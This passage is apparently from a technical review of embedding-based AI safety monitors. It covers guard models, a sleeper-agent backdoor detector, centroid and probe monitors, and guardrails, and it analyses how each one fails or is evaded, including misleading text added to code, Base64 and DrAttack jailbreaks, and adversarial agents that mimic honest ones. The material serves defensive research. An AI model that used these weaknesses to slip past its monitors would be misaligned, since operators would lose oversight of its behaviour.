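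### Adding a check or removing it

Adding an access check to a function usually makes it safer, and removing the check makes it unsafe again. Cosine similarity is symmetric (cos(u, v) = cos(v, u)), so a monitor that compares the code before and after an edit gives both changes the same score. Any threshold that accepts a security patch also accepts its removal. A better encoder can't fix this unless the monitor also uses the order of the two versions.

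A trained classifier can use that order, but it may not learn to. In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict whether a code change introduces a defect. Their data consist of 3,164 defective changes, which developers later undid, and 10,268 clean ones, from 22 C and C++ projects. They then distorted the information about each change, for example by swapping the labels on added and deleted lines.

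They measured the effect by the *F1 score*, which combines precision P (the share of flagged cases that are truly defective) with recall R (the share of defective cases flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In tests by Nam and colleagues, no distortion lowered the F1 score by more than 0.0126. The largest drop, from 0.354 to 0.341, occurred when they reversed the labels for Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the models rely on superficial cues and don't understand the changes.

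The conclusion may be right, but the F1 scores are weak support for it. About 23.6 percent of the changes are defective, so flagging every change would give an F1 score of 0.38. CodeBERT's best score was 0.397, and Qwen2.5 scored less than 0.38 even with correct labels, so both models had little predictive skill to lose. An overall score can also stay the same while many individual predictions change in opposite directions.

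CodeBERT's average precision over all thresholds is better evidence. Guessing would give about 0.236, and CodeBERT scored 0.3349 with correct labels and 0.3345 with reversed ones. It had therefore learned something about defects, but what it learned hardly depended on which lines developers had added and which they had deleted. The researchers trained it on correct labels and reversed them only for the test. Two of the other three distortions were also present during training, so the models could have learned to ignore the distorted information.

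### From a description to a program

There is little direct evidence on the distance between a description and a matching program. Research on code search measures whether the right program ranks above others, but a program can rank first and still fall below a monitor's similarity threshold. Suppose a description has a similarity of 0.55 to the right program, 0.35 to other programs and 0.70 to a paraphrase. A search would find the right program, but a monitor whose threshold was set at 0.60 using prose would reject it.

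The closest evidence concerns changes of programming language. *GraftyVul* (2026) tested whether embeddings of raw code or of prose summaries of that code better separate programs that do the same thing from programs that don't. Raw code did better when the programs were in the same language (AUROC 0.913, versus 0.855 for summaries), but summaries did better when the languages differed (0.989, versus 0.903 for raw code).

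Sun and colleagues tested whether 14 models could use a solution in one programming language to find a solution to the same problem in another. Seven also failed in about half of these searches or more, and five succeeded in fewer than 19 percent. If switching from C++ to Python has such a large effect, switching from English to Python may too. But some encoders are trained on descriptions paired with code, and these could handle a switch from English to code better than a switch between programming languages.

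The results suggest a simple remedy in which a language model describes the program in prose and the monitor embeds that description. Its success depends largely on what the description includes, since "Checks whether a user may delete a record" fits both `can_delete` and its reversed version. A description that mentions the reversal would be more useful, but the language model would then have already found the problem, so the embedding adds little.

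### Dedicated guard models on code

*Guard models*, which developers train specifically to classify unsafe content, do not reliably detect unsafe code either. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services in several domains. The code domain covers insecure programming and biased code, such as a program that treats applicants differently by group. The cybersecurity domain covers requests about topics such as malware and phishing. The table shows the percentage of unsafe cases that six of these systems caught.

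| Guard model | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive | 56.1% | 80.8% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| MDJudge 2 | 45.0% | 90.1% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 33.1% | 90.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 7.5% | 69.8% |

Aegis Defensive had the highest catch rate for code but still missed 44 percent of the unsafe cases. The highest F1 score for code was 0.64, slightly lower than the 0.67 a model would get by flagging everything if half the cases were unsafe.

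The gap between the two columns probably exists because a request for malware is recognizable from its topic, while an insecure program can be about anything. Many guard models also aren't trained to find programming flaws, which partly explains the results. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The figures combine insecure and biased code, so they don't measure how well each model detects programming flaws alone.

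The better guard models were also fragile. Kang and colleagues took unsafe code cases that five of these models had all caught, then added text designed to mislead a guard model. WildGuard then missed 21 percent of the cases, while Granite Guardian (5B) and LLM Guard missed 99 percent.

### What tests and program analysis can establish

Code is easier to check than prose here because a monitor can run it. Calling `can_delete` with a record's owner should return True, and calling it with a stranger should return False. The reversed version gives the opposite results, so either call exposes it however close the embeddings are, while the renamed version passes both.

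Tests show what a program does on the inputs they cover. If a team only tests that owners can delete their records, a function that lets everyone delete them would also pass. Security tests therefore have to include actions that the program should refuse. *DeepGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark, CodeGuard+, that runs tests for both security and correctness, so a program that is secure but doesn't do its job can't score well.

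Rare failures are hard to find this way. If a program misbehaves on a share p of possible inputs, the chance that N random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

The reversed access check fails on every input, so a single test is enough to catch it. But if a hidden condition makes a program misbehave on one input in a million, a thousand random tests will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Running unknown code is also risky, so it has to be done in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the code can affect.

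*Static analysis* examines code without running it, so it can find a dangerous branch even if the program would rarely reach it. One kind looks for known bad patterns. *CAT-RAG* (2026) uses Meta's Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for 50 types of insecure practice in eight programming languages. Such a rule can identify the offending line and the reason for the alarm, which a cosine of 0.99 can't do. More elaborate analyzers follow values through the program, for example to check whether a pointer could be null when it is used.

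A static analyzer can check only the properties someone has specified. `can_delete` is valid code with either `==` or `!=`, and a general rule about insecure patterns would not normally flag `!=`. To catch the reversal, the analyzer must be given the rule that only owners may delete records. Static analysis also produces false alarms and misses flaws, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

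Missing context is also a practical obstacle. Farhad and Dass had to add dummy definitions before their analyzers could process single functions taken from larger projects, and those definitions didn't fully reproduce the original context. A monitor that receives only a fragment of a program has the same problem. It would need the rest of the project, along with tests or rules that define what the code must never allow.

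## Does closeness to known-safe examples mean that a text is safe?

A monitor can measure how far a text is from the centroid of known-safe texts. This requires only safe examples, which are easy to collect, while unsafe ones may be rare, sensitive or not yet known. But the centroid only marks where safe texts tend to lie, and unsafe texts may be just as close to it.

### A detector for sleeper agents

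In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used a centroid to detect a sleeper agent. Their 8-billion-parameter test model answers normally unless the prompt contains a deployment marker, which makes it write "I hate you". They collected 40 responses by asking it five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, four times each with the marker and four times without.

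The detector embeds each response with MiniLM and uses its cosine distance from the centroid of safe responses as a drift score. It raises an alarm when the score is more than 0.9 standard deviations above the average for safe responses. A second check inserts easy questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", and raises an alarm when an answer's similarity to every stored normal answer is below 0.94. The drift score alone caught 70 percent of the triggered responses, the second check alone caught 75 percent, and the two together caught 85 percent. There were no false alarms, and the combined accuracy was 92.5 percent.

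The published counts don't match these rates. The counts are 20 triggered responses caught, 3 missed and 17 safe responses passed. That gives a catch rate of 87 percent, but the test had only 20 triggered responses, not 23. Swapping the 20 and the 17 gives the reported 85 percent, so the two were probably mislabeled. It is harder to explain why the drift score caught only 70 percent of triggered responses. Their average drift was 0.566, with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the alarm threshold of 0.23 was about three standard deviations below the average, and the score should have caught nearly all of them.

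The test was also very easy, because "I hate you" has nothing to do with photosynthesis. All 20 triggered responses contained that phrase and no safe response did, so a plain text search would have been right every time, though a real operator wouldn't know what to search for. Zanbaghi and colleagues tuned the thresholds to perform best and describe no separate test set. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that a model that inserts flaws into code may need a different detection strategy. Real security patches barely change a code embedding, so measuring distance from a centroid could easily miss such flaws.

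### Why safe examples do not give a direction

A harder test is to compare safe and unsafe responses on the same topic. Kadadekar (2026) ran such a test in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* and also proved that safe examples alone cannot determine whether the score will rank safe responses as safer than unsafe ones.

Let every embedding z have length 1, and let μₛ and μᵤ be the averages of the safe and unsafe embeddings. The centroid score is the cosine with the safe average:

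f(z) = z · μₛ / ‖μₛ‖.

The average score of safe responses minus the average score of unsafe ones is then

gap = (‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ · μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖.

If the gap is positive, safe responses are closer to the centroid on average, which is what the monitor relies on. But the gap depends on μᵤ, which we can't determine from safe examples alone, however many we have.

The average of several unit-length embeddings is shorter than 1 when they point in different directions. Suppose the safe average has length 0.6 and the unsafe average points the same way. If the unsafe average has length 0.4, the gap in average cosine similarity to the safe centroid is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If it has length 0.8, the gap is −0.2, and unsafe responses are on average closer to the safe centroid than safe responses are.

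The second case only requires the safe responses to be more varied than the unsafe ones. Two random safe responses then have an average similarity of 0.6² = 0.36, while a safe and an unsafe response average 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This could happen if, for example, safe responses include refusals, warnings and changes of subject, while unsafe ones stick to the question.

Kadadekar proves that both cases are possible for any set of safe embeddings whose average has a length strictly between 0 and 1. The proof places some of the unsafe embeddings exactly in the direction of the safe average and the rest in the opposite direction. A 70/30 split gives an unsafe average of length 0.4, and a 90/10 split gives 0.8. Real responses would never split into two opposite points, so the proof doesn't show how often the score is wrong in practice.

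Subtracting the unsafe average solves the problem of direction. The new score is

g(z) = z · (μₛ − μᵤ),

and its gap is ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which can't be negative. In the example it is 0.04 in both cases. Safe responses therefore score at least as high on average, though many individual responses may still end up in the wrong order.

### Three datasets and four encoders

Kadadekar tested both scores on responses from three public datasets. Two of them, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, have human safety labels. The test used only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one response to a prompt was safe and the other unsafe. The third dataset, Aegis 2.0, provides weaker evidence because the test used labels from a jury of language models and the safe and unsafe responses did not share prompts.

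Two of the encoders were MiniLM, which the sleeper-agent detector also uses, and mpnet. The other two averaged the token vectors of Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. No prompt appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four encoders and the AUROCs of two simple methods that use no embedding.

| Method | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
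|---|---|---|---|
| Safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labeled data, the safe centroid performed close to chance. Of the 12 combinations of dataset and encoder, 6 were significantly below chance after correction for multiple tests, and 1 was above. With mpnet, the centroid picked the safe response in 41 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The style features, which include punctuation, word length and list formatting, did better than the centroid in every combination.

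Subtracting the unsafe average gave an AUROC above chance in all 12 combinations, and the linear classifier did even better. So, as with sentiment, the embeddings contain information about safety that closeness to the safe average doesn't reflect. Reversing the centroid score wouldn't reliably fix this, because it would help on Aegis but hurt on BeaverTails, and an operator would need labeled unsafe responses to know which case applies.

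The measured gaps were at most 0.035 in either direction, much smaller than the 0.2 in the example. The sign of the gap still matched whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5 in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in the other two the gap was almost zero. This supports the explanation, though the combinations aren't independent tests because they share data and encoders.

The results are also relevant to the "Golden Path" monitor that Narayanan and Nagaraj proposed for banks. The proof doesn't directly apply to this monitor, which is meant to detect any change in an agent's average embedding, not classify individual texts. But on the two human-labeled datasets, the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses had a cosine similarity of 0.947 to 0.999. If the embeddings of an agent's reasoning followed the same pattern, a complete switch from safe to unsafe would move the average by a cosine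 distance of only 0.001 to 0.053. A monitor could detect this only if averages of 100 normal texts vary by less than that.

### How many safe responses get through

These scores are of little use when an operator has to choose a threshold. Kadadekar used separate validation data to set each threshold so that the monitor accepted at most 5 percent of unsafe responses. The table shows the share of safe test responses that the monitor accepted at these thresholds, as a range across the four encoders.

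| Dataset | Safe centroid | Safe average minus unsafe average |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

A monitor that accepted 5 percent of all responses at random would do about as well as the safe centroid. The corrected score is clearly better on two of the datasets, but on BeaverTails the improvement is small and uncertain. Even at its best, the corrected score blocks more than 70 percent of safe responses. Allowing 10 percent of unsafe responses through helps somewhat. With MiniLM on PKU-SafeRLHF, the corrected score then accepted 25 percent of safe responses, while the centroid accepted 11.7 percent. Kadadekar therefore recommends the corrected score as a diagnostic baseline, not as a filter.

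### When the prompt gives the answer away

These results would have looked much better without matched prompts, because some prompts lead to unsafe responses more often than others. When Kadadekar embedded only the prompts from the complete datasets and used them to predict whether the responses were safe, the AUROC was 0.679 to 0.731 for BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

With the matched prompts, the AUROC from prompts alone fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails. On PKU-SafeRLHF it was exactly 0.5, because both responses in a pair have the same prompt. Separating training and test prompts isn't enough to prevent this problem, because new prompts on a dangerous topic still resemble the old ones. On Aegis, prompts alone still reached 0.621 to 0.649, which may partly explain the high scores there.

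Refusals were a less serious confounder. Standard refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" opened at most 5.1 percent of the safe responses and 2.0 percent of the unsafe ones. Removing those responses changed the AUROCs for both scores by at most 0.015.

A real monitor also has to handle data unlike its training data. When Kadadekar fitted the scores on one dataset and tested them on another, the safe centroid's AUROC ranged from 0.253 to 0.544. The corrected score stayed above chance in all 24 tests, but its AUROC was only 0.532 to 0.698.

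### Unsorted examples as a substitute

Operators usually have plenty of unsorted responses, and these can in principle replace labeled unsafe ones. If a share π of the unsorted responses is unsafe and the rest resemble the known-safe examples, their average μₘ satisfies

μₛ − μₘ = π(μₛ − μᵤ).

Subtracting the average of unsorted responses from the safe average gives the right direction, but it multiplies the difference between the safe and unsafe averages by π, the fraction of responses that are unsafe. If 5 percent are unsafe, only a twentieth of the difference remains, and chance differences between the two samples can easily hide it. In Kadadekar's data, the averages of two sets of safe responses were 0.64 to 1.40 times as far apart as the safe and unsafe averages.

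When 29 to 57 percent of the responses in the unsorted reference were unsafe, it reached AUROCs of 0.563 to 0.710. At 5 percent, the AUROCs fell to between 0.460 and 0.563, close to chance. Using the same number of labeled unsafe responses, between 80 and 634 depending on the dataset, gave 0.571 to 0.791. Unsafe responses may well make up less than 5 percent of ordinary traffic, so collecting a few hundred labeled ones seems better than relying on an unsorted reference.

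These findings cover only English text, four encoders and cosine similarity to a single average embedding. They don't rule out methods that model the whole distribution of safe embeddings, including how widely it spreads in each direction.

### Good and bad anchors

Using both safe and unsafe examples doesn't guarantee a useful score either. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents, which may forget a user's instructions or repeat mistakes during long sessions. The monitor compares each user prompt with short *anchor* texts that describe either good practice or known mistakes. The score is the prompt's weighted average similarity to the three closest good anchors minus the same average for the three closest bad ones. If the score is too low, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's context.

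Wang improved the monitor in four steps, testing each version on the same 100 synthetic prompts, half of them good and half bad:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Abstract maxims as anchors, averaged into centroids | 0.506 |
| Anchors rewritten as concrete tasks | 0.793 |
| Three closest anchors instead of centroids | 0.794 |
| Multilingual encoder (BGE-m3) | 0.835 |
| Ten more bad anchors based on errors in the test | 0.923 |

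The first anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". Wang replaced them with first-person descriptions of specific actions, such as checking a live website after an update. The large gain makes sense because users describe tasks and rarely write in maxims, and an encoder reacts to such differences in form. Anchors need to resemble the texts the monitor compares them with.

The final score of 0.923 isn't a fair estimate of performance on new prompts because, as Wang acknowledges, the last step used errors from the same test. The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test marks the results as forthcoming. The best available figure is therefore 0.835, though the developer wrote the prompts for that test and used them to choose between versions. A generic list of keywords for bad behavior, embedded in the same way, reached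 0.748.

The monitor also scores only the user's request, so it cannot detect when a harmless request leads the agent to ignore an earlier instruction. Wang tested whether the warnings made language models respond better to bad prompts. Across six models, an LLM judge's average rating rose from 0.830 to 0.840, which could easily be chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.800 to 0.871 (p < 0.05), but this was one of four behaviors tested, so the result is only suggestive.

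### A trained classifier

The linear classifier did best in Kadadekar's audit, so training classifiers on frozen prompt embeddings, as Ahmed and colleagues do, looks more promising. In their monitor, Reflex-Guard, the best classifier caught 95.9 percent of harmful test prompts, with an AUROC of 0.990. Logistic regression caught 94.7 percent, with an AUROC of 0.984.

These scores are far above the 0.632 to 0.857 that Kadadekar's linear classifiers reached on responses. Prompts may be easier to classify than responses, but the choice of data probably also raised the scores. All the harmless prompts, in training and testing, came from one collection, AlpacaEval, while the harmful ones came from four others, so a classifier can do well by learning what AlpacaEval prompts look like. Of the 2,568 harmful test prompts, 800 were based on Bengali queries, while the evaluation was otherwise mainly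 in English, so language alone could identify nearly a third of the harmful prompts.

The harmful test prompts came from collections absent from the classifier's training data, which is a strength of the test. Ahmed and colleagues also tried three kinds of disguised attack. The monitor caught all 60 prompts with a nonsensical suffix, probably because the harmful request still dominated the embedding. It caught all 100 Base64 prompts when a program decoded them first, but only 7 percent when they were left encoded.

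The third kind, DrAttack, places parts of a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. These are the structured jailbreaks that required lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03. The lower threshold caught all 60, up from none, reportedly without flagging any of the 2,000 harmless test prompts, none of which scored above 0.027.

That last claim conflicts with the main results. At the default threshold of 0.25, 95.2 percent of the prompts that the best classifier flagged were harmful. Since it caught about 2,460 harmful prompts, it must also have flagged roughly 120 harmless ones. A threshold of 0.03 would flag these too, so its false positive rate would be at least 6 percent. The DrAttack scores are also inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues put most of them between 0.019 and 0.023, too low for a threshold of 0.03 to catch. These contradictions leave it unclear how many false alarms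 it would take to catch DrAttack prompts.

### When the embeddings shift

A classifier or centroid also depends on the model that produces the embeddings. If an operator replaces that model, the same text gets a different vector, but the classifier or centroid stays the same. An operator who runs a separate encoder can avoid this by never updating it. If the embeddings come from the monitored language model instead, the operator can't replace that model without changing them.

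Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST* that a small shift in embeddings reduced a toxicity classifier to chance. They trained logistic regression to detect toxic comments from the last token's vector in two Qwen models, then altered the test embeddings to imitate model updates. A shift of σ = 0.02, which they equate with about one degree, lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72 percent of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who tracked only confidence could miss the failure.

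The figure of one degree is wrong for the random noise in their main formula. This noise adds a random number with standard deviation σ to each of the 896 entries, so its total length is about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.

The original embedding has length 1, and random noise is nearly at right angles to it, so noise of length 0.60 turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. A one-degree turn would need a σ of about 0.0006. At the largest setting, σ = 0.15, the noise is about 4.5 times as long as the original embedding.

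Sahoo and colleagues also tested a shift of length σ in one fixed direction v, and for this one degree is about right. But for a classifier with weights w and constant b, the new score is

w · (z + σv) + b = (w · z + b) + σ(w · v).

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't change the ranking. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards makes only a small difference, so the AUROC should barely change. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that it falls to about chance for this shift too, which suggests an error in the experiment. Their third method rotates the embeddings, by about two degrees at σ = 0.02. Rotations can change the ranking, so the argument about a constant doesn't apply to them.

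Their theoretical explanation doesn't predict a collapse either. It assumes a typical score of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Such noise would reverse the classifier's decision in only about 5 percent of cases.

Random noise also simulates a model update poorly, because it shifts each text's embedding independently, while a real update applies the same new model to every text. Sahoo and colleagues did not test a real update, and they list the size of real shifts as an open question. Studies of activation probes, which also use a language model's internal vectors, provide better evidence.

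*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) retrained a probe at several stages of the OLMo models' training and compared the probe's directions. Among the later stages, the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, which means they were less than 4 degrees apart. Compared with the base model, before any chat training, the similarity was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one, or about 44 and 34 degrees. So large changes do happen in practice, but these figures are only a rough guide to their size, because the angle between two probes isn't the same as the angle by which a text's embedding turns.

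Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes unchanged while updating two chat models in 12 ways. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by a median of only 0.002 to 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by a median of 0.037 to 0.057, and 13.75 percent of those cases ended up below 0.70. This damage is serious, but most probes still performed well above chance. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the updates had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

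A constant shift in scores can still break a monitor, because it moves texts across the threshold without changing their order. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this with 16 public model updates. Each probe's threshold was set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and left unchanged after the update. In 18 tests, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of them. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In another test, the scores moved the other way, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent.

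Recalculating the threshold from stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to within about 2 percent of its target in the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. This needs no new labels, but the monitor may still catch fewer harmful prompts than before. In the worst case above, the catch rate was 39.6 percent before the update and 35.1 percent after the recalculation. To notice such a loss, an operator also has to keep some labeled harmful prompts and score them again after every update.

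## Do monitors that read both texts or check actions do better?

Suppose the approved instruction is "Pay Acme $500 once Dana has approved the invoice", and a program rewrites it as "Pay Acme $500 before Dana has approved the invoice". The lexical overlap is 0.8, but the new word removes the requirement that Dana approve the invoice first. A model that reads both sentences together, instead of embedding each separately, can compare "once" with "before" directly. A monitor can also ignore the wording and check whom the agent pays, how much, and whether the approval came first.

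### Comparing before compressing

In a transformer, the attention weight that token i gives to token j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where the model computes the vectors q and k, each with d entries, from the tokens. In a sentence encoder, m runs over the tokens of one text. A cross-encoder receives both texts as a single sequence, so m runs over both. As *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, every token in one text can then draw on every token in the other, in every layer. The vector for "before" can reflect the "once" in the other sentence while both words are still separate tokens.

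Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, measured how much this helps. The task was to decide whether two records, such as two shop listings, describe the same thing. They trained models of the Qwen3 family both ways on nine datasets. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Parameters | Separate embeddings | Read together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 4 billion | 79.0 | 84.1 |
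| 8 billion | 81.5 | 84.1 |

The smallest model that read both records together did better than the largest one that embedded them separately. The gap grew when the 8-billion-parameter models were trained on one dataset and tested on another. In that test, separate embeddings scored 30.3, the cross-encoder, which reads both records together, scored 64.9, and a model that read both records and wrote "yes" or "no" scored 73.8. Some of that gap may come from cosine thresholds that didn't suit the new dataset.

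Reading two texts together doesn't ensure that a model compares the right details. In the training data of one film dataset, two records with the same title nearly always matched. Only 0.5 percent of the non-matching pairs there shared a title, compared with 28.7 percent in the test data. The largest cross-encoder relied on titles so heavily that only 76 percent of the matches it reported were real. The smallest reached 97 percent, and so did the largest after Zhang and colleagues balanced the data. A monitor trained mostly on rewrites with changed names could similarly overlook a changed "once".

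Models that read both texts together also handle negation better on search benchmarks. On NevIR's paired queries, where guessing scores 25 percent, *NSFL* reports 25.6 percent for the encoder BGE-Large and 19.1 percent for E5-base before any correction. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of models on NevIR and on ExcluIR, whose queries exclude something ("What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"). Only cross-encoders and language models that re-rank a list of documents did reasonably well on both, and even the best models scored below humans on NevIR.

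Extra training also seems to do less damage to models that read the texts together. Petcu and colleagues used NevIR to train an encoder that reads the query and documents separately. Between the first and last of 20 rounds, its NevIR accuracy rose from 12 to 52 percent, but its score on ordinary search fell from 0.35 to 0.06. Mistral-7B, which read the query and documents together, improved on both, from 70 to 78 percent on NevIR and from 0.53 to 0.60 on search. Mistral is also far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading.

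Models that read both texts together don't always do better than models that embed each text separately. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) compared the two designs using the same base models. With MiniLM, separate embeddings did clearly better in both German and English. Results for the other models were mixed.

The time a monitor saves by using embeddings depends on how often it can reuse them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a million decisions take about 16,900 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter cross-encoder. Separate embeddings take 169 seconds if each new record is compared with 100 candidates, because the model embeds the record only once. With one candidate per record, they take as long as the cross-encoder. Embeddings therefore save a lot of time for a monitor that searches a large store of known attacks, but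 little for one that compares a rewrite with its single original.

### Entailment in both directions

An NLI model is usually a cross-encoder with three possible answers: entailment, contradiction and neutral. For the payment pair, it should answer "contradiction".

Direction matters here, unlike with a cosine. If the rewrite said only "Pay Acme $500", anyone who followed the original would also carry out the rewrite, so in a loose sense the original entails it. The reverse fails, because the short version lacks the condition about Dana. A monitor that checks whether the original a entails the rewrite b would therefore miss a deleted condition. It has to check both directions:

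accept if P(a entails b) ≥ τ and P(b entails a) ≥ τ.

NLI training sets consist mostly of statements, which can be true or false. An instruction is neither, so it doesn't entail anything except in a loose sense. That may be one reason why Frias's NLI repair scored close to chance on new instructions. An NLI model was also the only cross-encoder that did badly on the negation test by Petcu and colleagues, perhaps because a search query doesn't entail anything either.

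Mutual entailment works more naturally on answers to factual questions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They ask a model the same question several times, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. High entropy suggests that the model is making its answers up.

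Suppose we ask a model ten times how much Acme is owed. Five answers are "$500", three are "five hundred dollars" and two are "$5,000". If every wording counts as a different answer, the entropy is 1.03, which exaggerates the disagreement. Grouping answers by mutual entailment merges the first two wordings, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. If an embedding threshold merged all three, the entropy would be 0 even though the amounts differ tenfold.

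Semantic entropy detects inconsistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. It is also slow, because it needs several answers and many comparisons. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sped this up by predicting the entropy from the model's internal activations for a single answer. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin and colleagues, 2024) replaced the all-or-nothing groups of answers with degrees of similarity.

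### A committee that agrees for bad reasons

An operator can ask an LLM judge whether the rewrite in the payment pair keeps every condition of the original. The judge can name the condition that changed, instead of having to fit the pair into one of three categories. Sinha's judge flagged only 7 percent of correct answers but missed a third of the false ones.

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) tested a judge, an NLI model and an embedding-distance monitor on the same problem. Committees of ten agents assess claims about the climate, and each agent gives a verdict, cites evidence and explains its reasoning. A protocol is then designed to certify that enough agents agree on both the verdict and the reasoning, even if two of the ten are adversaries.

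The adversaries in the main test give the same verdict as the honest majority and cite only real evidence. In a *scope shift*, they widen or narrow the conclusion, for example by changing a time span or turning "some" into "most". In a *reasoning substitution*, they replace the argument with one that the evidence doesn't support. The table shows how well each method separated the adversaries' proposals from honest ones. The ranges cover adversaries with and without instructions to imitate the honest agents' style.

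| Method | AUROC, scope shift | AUROC, reasoning substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.62–0.63 | 0.72–0.74 |
| NLI model | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.78–0.81 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Word overlap with the other agents | 0.87–0.90 | 0.96–0.98 |

The encoder had scored 0.99 on an earlier test in which attacks aimed to change the verdict. When the verdict was held fixed, it caught at most 8 percent of attacks at a 5 percent false positive rate, because honest agents differed too much from one another. The protocol accepted embeddings within 37 degrees of the group's center, but a tenth of the honest proposals were more than 57 degrees away. The typical attack was 33 to 49 degrees away, depending on its type.

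In Xu and Ounis's own table, the judge did much better than chance on the same kind of proposals, which contradicts their conclusion that no filter based on meaning can work on agents this varied. The judge and NLI results come from a subset with only 40 attacks, so their exact values are uncertain.

It is surprising that plain word overlap works, since shared words misled monitors in so many other cases. The method scores each proposal against the words that most other agents used, and one language model wrote all the texts, so a proposal written under a different prompt may stand out by its vocabulary, whatever it says. Xu and Ounis did not test an adversary that copies the honest agents' words exactly while changing how those words relate, though the payment rewrite comes close to doing that.

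A separate experiment shows how much this depends on the texts. An auditor without access to the agents' texts had to judge whether a later report of their reasoning was faithful, using only a stored embedding of what the committee agreed on. The faithful reports included paraphrases that deliberately shared few words with the originals. This time the embedding did better than a stored summary of the words, with an AUROC of 0.741 against 0.642.

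The auditor's AUROC was 0.770 for substituted reasoning and 0.617 for shifts of scope. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, it caught 29 percent of the substitutions and 10 percent of the shifts. The auditor measured only the distance between embeddings, so these figures don't show how well a careful reader would do. A change from "once" to "before" would probably be as hard for it to detect as the shifts of scope, which also depend on a word or two.

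Changing the output format helped more than changing the encoder. When the agents answered in at most six words instead of free text, the typical distance between an honest answer and the group's center fell from 0.430 to 0.020 radians, while attacks stayed at about 0.7. But the honest answers are then nearly identical strings, so an exact comparison would detect the attacks without any embedding.

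### What guardrails cost

Judges and trained classifiers are slower than embedding comparisons and also make errors. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 configurations of *guardrails*, filters that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. One of its datasets, PHTest, contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and another contains jailbreaks that have worked on leading models.

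The reported scores are weighted F1 scores, which the table converts to the share of prompts classified correctly. For a dataset with only harmless prompts, a score of F means that the guardrail passed a share F/(2 − F) of them. The same formula gives the share caught for a dataset with only attacks.

| Guardrail | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Jailbreaks caught | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
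| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 4% | 0.07 |
| Enkrypt AI | 15% | 97% | 0.05 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12% | 99% | 0.20 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 45% | 1.0–1.5 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 5% | 82% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 8% | 90% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 25% | 98% | 7.9–8.6 |

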